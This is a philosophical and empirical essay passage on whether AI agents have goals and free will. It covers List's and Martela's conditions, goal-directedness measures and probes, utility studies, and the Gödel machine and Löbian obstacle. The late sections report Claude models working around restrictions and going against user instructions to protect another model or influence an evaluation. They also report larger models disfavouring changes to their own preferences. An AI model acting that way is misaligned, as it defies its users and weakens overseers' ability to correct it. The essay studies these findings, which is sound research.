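
Dung reports that Butlin thinks systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions and act on those facts. Dung thinks this shows only goal-directed control. He suggests that to act for a reason in the full sense, a system may also have to recognise it as a reason and be able to endorse or reject it, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of second-order volitions. Few people would dispute that today's agents have goals in the minimal sense, but it is unresolved whether they act for reasons in Dung's full sense.

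### List's conditions and a present-day agent

Christian List builds a theory of free will on Dennett's approach. He wants the ordinary capacity that a judge has in mind when distinguishing a premeditated crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes. An entity has this capacity, List argues, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
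- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

**Intentional agency.** List treats a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how things are to be. The agent with the blocked download has plausible candidates for both, since the error message changes what it does next and the goal of a working chart guides its choices. List acknowledges that a language model may contradict itself from one user to another, which suggests that its answers don't come from stable beliefs. The scaffold reduces this problem within a job by sending the model the same goal and record at every step.

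So the best candidate for the agent is the whole arrangement rather than the model alone. List likewise attributes free will to the whole system rather than the computer, just as we say that a person, not a brain, chooses. But the system's boundaries are unclear. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states belong to a running copy of a model, a single conversation thread or something else.

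**Alternative possibilities.** A computer seems to fail this condition, because its complete state at one moment fixes what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Let *x* be the complete state of a coding agent, including its weights, every character of its record and the random numbers that the software uses to pick words. The software turns *x* into a next state *f*(*x*), so only one action can follow. Now let *M* be the description "it wants a chart and believes the download is blocked". Many complete states fit *M*, and they may lead to different actions. The options open to the agent are then:

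{ the action that *f*(*x*) produces : *x* fits *M* }

Suppose one wording of the error message leads the agent to search the disk and another leads it to draw the chart by hand. Then both actions are possible given *M*, even though only one is possible given each *x*.

This argument is not enough by itself, because the weather has alternative possibilities of the same kind. "Low pressure over the Atlantic" fits many arrangements of air molecules, some of which bring rain, but nobody thinks the weather chooses. List must also claim that the possibilities are options for an agent, and he argues that any explanation in terms of beliefs and desires already assumes this. If he is right, a system that meets the condition of intentional agency will usually meet the condition of alternative possibilities too. Critics who think free will requires the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances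 will not accept this, although in a deterministic world people would not meet that standard either.

List thinks an agent can be predictable and still have other options. He discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to take back his criticisms. List thinks Luther could have taken them back, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that never deletes a failing test may still have the option of deleting one.

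List's test for causal control has two parts. The agent would not have acted as it did without the intention, and it would act that way again with the same intention in similar circumstances. A developer could check this by running the chart job many times with different wording but the same goal, then running it with a different goal, asking the agent only to report whether the library was available. If the agent looked for another route in the first set of runs and stopped to report in the second, the goal, rather than the wording, would be causing the difference.

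This is good evidence, but it is limited because the developer varied an external instruction rather than an intention inside the agent. The instruction may work through a goal represented in the network or by setting off a collection of habits. Experimenters would get stronger evidence by finding a candidate for the goal in the model's internal activity, changing it while keeping the instruction the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changed to match.

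There is therefore a good case that a present-day coding agent meets List's conditions while it pursues a task. The case is weak for preferences that models only report, because *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that the chance to satisfy them made no difference to the models' work.

### Martela's stronger claim

List argues, mostly conditionally, that AI systems have free will if their behaviour is best explained by treating them as agents that choose. Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argues that some systems already qualify. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) considers two agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act: Voyager, which plays the building game Minecraft, and a fictional military drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his finding that generative AI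 meets all three conditions for free will.

Martela calls this *functional free will*. A system has it if we can't understand its behaviour without assuming that it makes free choices. Martela judges this by observing the system from outside because, as ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains, we can never observe anything from the inside.

Voyager is the more useful of the two cases because other researchers can run it and look for rival explanations. The drone's behaviour is invented, so it can show what the theory implies but cannot be evidence about real machines. Martela's claim is also harder to defend than List's. To show that we *must* assume free choice, Martela has to rule out every other workable explanation, including any that researchers might later find by studying the inside of the network. List only has to show that choice explains the behaviour better than the alternatives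 do.

### Thermostats and chess programs

If a system has beliefs and desires whenever attributing them to it helps predict its behavior, a thermostat seems to have them. It "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is colder. A chess program "wants" to win. A theory that attributes free will to either of them is arguably no longer about free will.

List answers that we should attribute free will only where an explanation in terms of choice is better than the alternatives. We can explain everything the thermostat does more simply by describing its switch. He says the same of a chess program, which we can treat as a rule that assigns one next position to each position on the board.

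The answer works for the thermostat, but I find it unconvincing for chess, and so might List's own allies.

Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move by working through the rule that specifies the next position by hand, but "it will try to capture the queen" is often a good guess. The rule also has to include the program's objective to specify that position, and List concedes in a footnote that this may reintroduce choice. Dennett and Dung both accept that a chess program has goals in a minimal sense.

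Shevlin's answer is better. A chess program's "beliefs" concern only the board, and it can't combine them with anything else. A language model has belief-like states about almost every subject people write about, can combine them to reach new conclusions and, as part of an agent, can act on them. The difference is one of degree, but it is very large. Accepting that agency comes in degrees raises a problem for List and Martela, though. If agency decreases gradually from people down to thermostats, where free will begins is partly a matter of convention.

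### Whether the will is in the eye of the observer

Suppose engineers publish a tool that predicts every command a coding agent will give, using only the numbers inside the agent's network. If having a will meant that observers needed the idea of a will to predict what the agent does, the agent would lose its will when the tool was published, even though the agent itself had not changed.

List avoids this result by treating a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as agency itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability to drive. Dennett insisted that the intentional stance picks out "real patterns", and Dung also holds that minimal goals are objective patterns in behaviour. The engineers' tool would predict that the agent searches the disk in one case and draws the chart by hand in another. Someone who used only the tool could miss that both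 cases lead to a chart.

This is a strong reply, but it is in some tension with part of List's reply about chess programs. He suggests there that complex AI may qualify because explanations without intentions are "practically infeasible", but what is feasible depends on who is explaining. His argument would be stronger if it relied on the pattern alone.

A goal can be a real pattern even if it is brief. *The Embodied Hijack* argues that the intentional stance works reliably on animals because a living body keeps itself going over time, and that its success is fragile without such stability. A coding agent's goal may last for a whole job and disappear when the next session starts with a fresh record. In that case, the functional view supports attributing a will to the agent during the job, but not a lasting character with plans of its own.

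### Feeling, responsibility and the choice of ends

List treats consciousness as separate from agency, though many people will say that nothing can want anything unless it feels something. On his view, a being could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. Companies are his most familiar example of agents that are not organisms. Economists can explain what a firm does by its aim of making a profit without supposing that the firm feels anything. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* likewise treats whether a system can have experiences that feel good or bad as a further question with its own conditions.

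*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List has described only functional autonomy. It argues that strong free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that caring about values requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. It cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. Those studies are evidence of what people mean by "free will", but they don't show that a system needs feelings to revise its goals.

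The same paper warns that developers could escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. List's view does not excuse them, because he holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought that animals arguably lack. A dog may choose to bite the postman, but its owner is still responsible. Martela does not claim that AI agents are conscious, or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

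The requirement that an agent be able to revise its goals is harder to answer. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) denies that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it operates within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This is too strong as a description of how AI agents choose their means, since nobody programmed the coding agent to draw its chart by hand, but it is more plausible as a description of their ultimate ends. An employee also works toward someone else's goals, but can decide that the work is not worth doing and resign.

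An agent could meet all three of List's conditions for free will while choosing only between ways of doing what its user asked. It would then have free will in List's sense, but not a will in the sense of being able to set or endorse its own ends.

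## What tests of goal-directedness measure and what they find

Researchers can test how strongly a system pursues a goal without first deciding whose goal it is. They need a number that is high for a mouse that heads for cheese and low for one that wanders, and a way to calculate it for a machine.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) derive a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) from Dennett's intentional stance. MEG is how much better we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

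The goal takes the form of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. In the main example, a mouse stands at a fork with cheese on one side. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, so getting it counts as +1 and missing it as −1.

Real mice make mistakes, and a hypothesis on which the mouse always takes the best path would fail at the first wrong turn. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each level they take the behaviour that does exactly that well and is otherwise as random as possible, so they assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its skill. At a single fork, the probability that the mouse takes direction *d* is then:

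P<sub>β</sub>(*d*) = exp(β · U(*d*)) / ∑<sub>*d′*</sub> exp(β · U(*d′*))

Here U(*d*) is the utility of going that way and β stands for skill. If β is 0, the mouse might as well toss a coin, and the larger β is, the more reliably it gets the cheese. The score is the improvement over chance for whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[log P<sub>β</sub>(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

E is the average over what the mouse actually does, and *n* is the number of directions. If the mouse makes several decisions, the calculation adds up the improvements.

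If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting β is about 1.10, which gives the same probability. The base-2 logarithm of the predicted probability is about −0.15 when the mouse turns towards the cheese and −3.32 when it turns away, or −0.47 on average. For a coin-toss prediction, it is always −1. The mouse's score is the difference between these averages, 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score in bits |
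|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times in ten scores as high for goal-directedness as one that seeks it just as often, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers who want to distinguish the two can make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance.

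The score is best understood as an amount of evidence. One fork can supply at most one bit and ten forks at most ten, so comparing a mouse's score at a fork with a coding agent's score on a day's work makes no sense. A system also scores zero towards anything it can't affect, which fits Richard Sutton's view that a goal must involve changing the world.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for pursuing the official goal fell again, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score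 stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares.

These experiments involved no language models, and MEG is hard to apply to one. If a model gives the same output every time, we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly those words, and the model would get the top score for it. A useful test therefore has to look at outcomes in an environment where the experimenter can also run other behaviours for comparison. In a large environment, the calculation may take too much computing power.

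MEG also can't separate effort from ability. A mouse with a blocked nose might search hard for the cheese but find it only 55% of the time, so its MEG score would be close to zero.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that corrects for ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

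GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>]) / (E[*R*<sub>full</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>])

*R* is how well the model does, *R*<sub>random</sub> is how well it would do by choosing at random, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if it does poorly.

Estimating *R*<sub>full</sub> is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues set tasks that break down into smaller ones and test the model on the smaller ones separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The experimenters first ask the model only to estimate one block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers, each time adding errors like the model's to real block heights and stacking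 the two blocks that seem tallest.

Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the simulation predicts that the model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- *Information gathering* is the tallest-tower task.
- *Cognitive effort* gives the model the heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
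- *Plan and execute* also makes the model build the two towers, while the software randomly alters 20% of its actions and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- *The combined task* is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and on the two tasks that involved measuring, they scored so close to 1 that the shortfall may be noise. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%.

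When models fell short, it was often because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and moved on without doing so. Long transcripts, which can make models perform worse, don't fully explain the result. When the experimenters led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole job themselves.

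The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in the same order on a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not close the gap.

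The measure depends on the model trying its hardest at the small tasks. A model that was equally lazy at everything would look less able than it is and could score close to 1. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers often train models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity, but the test counts only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

Newer models have since superseded all eight. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study on the leading models of 2026, and repeating it with the same blocks would probably add little. *GDM paper* points out that a test on which the best models already score above 95% can't show whether later ones are more goal-directed. The original study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. Today's agents depend heavily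 on such reasoning, so the 2025 results are poor evidence about them.

The nearest thing to a follow-up is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate walled grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes on bigger and more crowded grids, as any navigator would. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

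Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. On a grid with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67% of the time. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that the instruction did not always override this. The model was weakly drawn to something nobody had asked it to get, which looks more like distraction than ambition.

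### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are much more damaging than others.

The first example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good because none can get the mouse any cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random counts as following the best one. A stone that can't move and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns illustrate the same point.

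MEG handles these cases. If both directions lead to the same result, the formula predicts a coin toss for every value of β, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in a maze with no cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. That is true but harmless, because a score of zero means that none of them is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability might deal with such cases. In fact the corrected formula gives them no score, because even full use of the mouse's abilities would achieve no more than chance, and the formula then divides zero by zero. Having no score seems acceptable for cases like these, as it would for a stone, which has no abilities to use.

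Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or be content to wait. Each description fits what the mouse did at the fork. Adding a condition to any goal produces another candidate, so the list never ends.

Experimenters can rule out some candidate descriptions by creating situations where those descriptions predict different behaviour, such as replacing the cheese with a fresh piece or feeding the mouse first. When the goal on the windy grid was enlarged, for example, the agent's behaviour fitted "reach the nearest goal squares" better than "reach any goal square", and MEG detected the difference. But no finite set of tests will leave exactly one description. MacDermott and colleagues add that a goal which predicts behaviour well in one setting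 may fail in another, so a score holds only for the range of situations tested.

This limits what a score can mean, but it doesn't show that goal-directedness is subjective. Speed also has no value until someone chooses a reference point, and two people who choose the same one will measure the same speed. Likewise, two laboratories that agree on a utility function, an environment and a set of decisions should calculate the same MEG. Any claim that a system is goal-directed should therefore name the goal and, ideally, the rival descriptions that the test ruled out.

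The most serious objection in practice concerns interactions between several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each able to smell the cheese and watch the other. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, which in turn depends on how the first reasons. Game theory has methods for such problems, but they require assumptions about what the players know and whether they cooperate, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

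Neither measure solves this problem in general. An experimenter could hold one mouse's behaviour fixed and treat that mouse as part of the maze, but this stops working once the mouse starts to adapt. Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams and alongside people, where a reliable score would be most useful but is hardest to get.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal-directedness scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They also recommend watching agents in realistic simulations. That is good advice, but an observer still has to decide which behaviour counts as persistent and what goal it is directed towards.

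### Looking for goals inside the network

If behaviour fits too many descriptions, the network's internal activity might help researchers choose between them. They look for information there with a *probe*, a small program trained to read a particular fact from that activity.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded in every situation. To imitate this contrast in a language model, they trained some copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B to predict one randomly chosen fragment of each text and other copies to predict every fragment. A probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy from their internal activity, and it still worked on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems.

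This result is modest, and Xu and Rivera call it preliminary. The probe detected how often a model had received feedback in training, which doesn't by itself show that the model has goals, since a model that learns from one word per text isn't obviously planning anything.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work. Two systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so there may be no common pattern to find. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse might always end up with cheese while searching only for something yellow, and a probe of its brain would find a representation of yellow but none of cheese. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a probe to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

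That experiment is weaker than it looks, because its probe used the raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used the activity that the weights produce. A probe's failure on the weights doesn't show that it would also fail on the activity.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid, and tried to reconstruct the grid from that activity alone. The better of their two kinds of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It located walls imprecisely, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids.

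The researchers could then check whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map reconstructed from inside the model. On average, 58% were. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal, a distinction that a purely behavioural score like MEG can't make. The figure is probably too high, since some wrong moves would fit a slightly inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which shows that the probe missed some of the information the model was using.

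The probes also detected traces of plans. After the model had reasoned about a grid but before it moved, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Predicting several moves ahead was harder. The best probe got all of the next five moves right in only 7% of cases, though guessing would do so in about 0.1%.

Being able to read a goal's location from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses that information. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choices shifted only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They describe the causal link as an open challenge. There is decent evidence that the model represents where its goal is, but much weaker evidence that this particular representation steers its choices.

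### Whether models have stable preferences

The navigation and building tests all give the model a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the models no goal and looked for preferences they already had. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and made them choose the one they preferred, repeating each question and swapping the order of the options.

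They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each event *x* gets an average utility μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a variance σ<sub>*x*</sub>², which allows for wavering. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. The probability is 50% if the average utilities are equal and about 84% if they differ by the value of the square root. No set of utilities could fit the answers of a model with no consistent ranking.

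The larger models' answers fitted a utility function well. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers, for example, a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as a rational chooser would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

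The rankings by GPT-4o and its smaller version also stayed much the same when the experimenters translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors or buried them in pages of software logs. The experimenters could also use probes to estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models.

Some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to pick option A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the question gave no option for. They show that counting such answers as ties makes the utilities predict other choices better. This is reasonable, but part of the coherence then depends on how the experimenters handled inconsistent answers.

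Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. The evidence for coherence is strong, at least for models of that generation, which newer ones have since replaced. It is less clear that coherent answers amount to values. Human text contains a lot of information about which events people consider better, and a model that learned this ranking well would answer coherently whether or not it cared about the events. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and they suggest overlapping training data as the cause.

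In a side experiment, the researchers asked a model to answer as various American politicians, and each character had its own utilities. Those of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. If one network can produce several distinct rankings on request, its default ranking may belong to the assistant character that its developers trained it to play.

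The answers also show only what the models say. Even the question about the museum fire is hypothetical and compares one statement with another. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the models did not work better when given the chance to bring about outcomes they preferred. Together, the two studies suggest that language models have stable opinions about what is better, but give little reason to think that the models act on them.

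### Pursuing a goal and owning it

A high score on either measure shows that a system pursues a goal, but not that the goal is its own. If a hungry mouse and a mouse trained to turn left always take the same path, they get the same MEG. Everitt and colleagues' measure covers only goals that the experimenter has put in the prompt, so a perfect score on it indicates something closer to obedience than to independence.

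MEG can't separate ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. An agent that keeps a server running only because its task requires one could look as if running the server were its final goal.

A variation on the fork shows what kind of result would bear on ownership. Suppose there is no cheese, and the experimenter tells an agent to go left in half of the trials and right in the other half. We can calculate the agent's score for two rival goals:

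| Behaviour | Score for "go left" | Score for "go where told" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes where told | 0 | 1 bit |
| Goes left 90% of the time, whatever the instruction | 0.53 bits | 0 |

Without the instructions to go right, the experimenter could hardly tell these agents apart. With them, the experimenter can see that one agent's behaviour depends entirely on someone else's wishes, while the other has a tendency that the instructions did not supply. Researchers could test a real agent the same way by varying the task, the wording and the character it plays, and looking for an aim that predicts its behaviour throughout, including when it is told to do something else.

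Most of the published evidence about persistence comes from agents that are doing what someone asked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases with minimal real-world impact in which its Claude models did things they should not have, including working around restrictions. These cases are evidence of persistence at a given task, but they reveal little about whether the models had any aim beyond it. In a risk report on one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to get something done, but did not believe that it had "dangerous coherent goals".

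Other case studies come closer to the second row of the table. Anthropic describes models that went against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague, and says that in such cases a model "pursues its own motivation". If the motivation appears only in scenarios that resemble a familiar story about rebellious machines, the model may be playing a part. The case for calling the motivation the model's own would be stronger if the same aim appeared in ordinary settings where nothing hinted at it, and if the model found new ways to pursue it when the old ones stopped working.

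Even then, a system may not endorse a tendency that persists despite instructions. GPT-OSS-20B still tended to go for useless keys when instructed to go somewhere else, and that hardly seems a considered choice. Frankfurt's condition requires the system to have some attitude to its own aims, and *Utility Engineering* reports one relevant result. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more strongly it tended to rank futures with more drastic reversals lower. This looks like a preference about preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that it doesn't show present-day models actively resisting such changes.

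Stronger evidence would be an agent that restrained or protected an aim without being asked, like the one that adds a safeguard against its own tampering, and did so again across different tasks and characters.

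## Whether self-improvement needs an agent that wants it

AI might improve itself in two quite different ways. An agent that protected its own aims would have to decide whether becoming more capable served them, but systems can also become more capable without deciding anything.

In one picture of self-improvement, an agent judges that a change to itself would serve its goals, and makes the change. In the other, a process improves a line of systems, none of which wants anything. Evolution produced eyes this second way. Animals that saw slightly better left more offspring, but no animal was trying to improve its descendants' sight.

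A company's training pipeline can work in much the same way. Suppose a model writes 50 variations on the code that trained it. A program trains a small model with each variation, tests the small models and keeps the variation that produced the best one. The company trains its next full-sized model with that code, and the new model writes the next 50 variations. If each model writes better variations than the last, the improvement is recursive. The company's staff want this, but the models only have to write code when the program prompts them.

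Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs only the second picture, but most of the theory concerns the first. An agent that controls how it is rewritten would need a way to tell whether a change was an improvement, and a reason to trust what it would become.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest version of the first picture is a design by the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

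The machine starts with two subprograms. One works on the machine's task and can be an ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a possible rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. A typical measure of worth is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *t* is the present step, *T* is the last one and *r* is the reward at each step. The machine makes the rewrite as soon as it proves that:

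u(switch now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The proof has to start from axioms that the designers supply. Besides ordinary mathematics and probability theory, the axioms must describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- what each computation and action costs, and which inputs count as rewards
- how the environment may respond to the machine's actions
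- the machine's initial code, including the part that searches for proofs
- the utility function u.

The machine must prove that switching to the new code now is better than continuing to search, not just that the new code is better than the old. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and solves 10 problems an hour, each worth one unit of reward. It finds a rewrite that would let it solve 12 an hour, but only by deleting the proof searcher to free up memory. Switching would earn 12,000 units, compared with 10,000 for never changing. But if another 100 hours of searching would turn up a rewrite that solves 15 an hour, waiting would earn 100 × 10 + 900 × 15, or 14,500. If its axioms are true, the machine can't prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching.

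The proof also covers later rewrites, because u includes every reward that depends on what the new code later changes. The machine doesn't always have to calculate these totals. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

The design has never become a practical way to build AI. One limit comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine can't adopt an improvement unless it can prove that the improvement is useful. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much with an improvement they can't prove useful either. But people adopt unproven improvements all the time because they seem to work.

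The time needed to find a proof is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's search method tries short proof-finding programs first and gives them more time. If a program of *l* instructions would find the proof in *f* steps, and the programming language has *K* possible instructions, the search takes roughly *f* × *K*<sup>*l*</sup> steps. The method is optimal in a technical sense because the factor *K*<sup>*l*</sup> doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But with 10 possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, the factor is 10<sup>20</sup>. At a billion steps a second, the search could take about 3,000 years even if the program needed only one step. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof.

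The hardest axioms to write are those about the environment. Schmidhuber allows them to be very weak, such as the assumption that some unknown computer program generates the machine's inputs. But little follows from weak axioms, and nobody knows how to write axioms which imply that a certain change to a language model's weights will make the model more useful to the public. A better theorem prover would shorten the search for proofs, but it wouldn't supply those axioms.

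*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Developers now usually test a change instead of proving that it will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, also tests its changes.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent with good axioms and unlimited time would have trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. It shows that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to the most straightforward version.

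Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam and moves a gate only if it can prove that the reservoir won't overflow. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out every move the successor will make, and if it could, it would have less need of a successor. So it has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will move a gate only if it has proved that the move is safe.
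2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore every move the successor makes will be safe.

The second step causes the trouble. The agent and its successor use the same proof system, *T*, so the agent has to prove within *T* that everything *T* proves is true.

Löb's theorem says that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* can prove φ itself. The argument uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself and means "if *T* proves *S*, then φ". If *T* trusts itself about φ, it can reason as follows:

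1. Suppose *T* proves *S*.
2. *T* can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves *S*.
3. Combining this with *S* gives *T* a proof of φ.
4. *T* trusts its own proofs of φ, so φ is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if *T* proves *S*, then φ. But that is what *S* means, so *T* has now proved *S*.
6. Since *T* has proved *S*, φ follows.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove that φ is true whenever *T* proves it, then *T* could prove that 0 equals 1. A consistent proof system therefore can't prove in general that the statements it proves are true. It can do so for a particular statement only, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, "when it already knows the answer".

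One way around the problem is to give the agent a stronger proof system than its successor. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*<sub>2</sub> be *T*<sub>1</sub> plus the same axiom about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>10</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>9</sub>. But this is a poor basis for a series of agents that are supposed to keep getting better, because each generation has a weaker proof system than the one before. After ten generations the agents are back to *T* and can approve no more successors this way.

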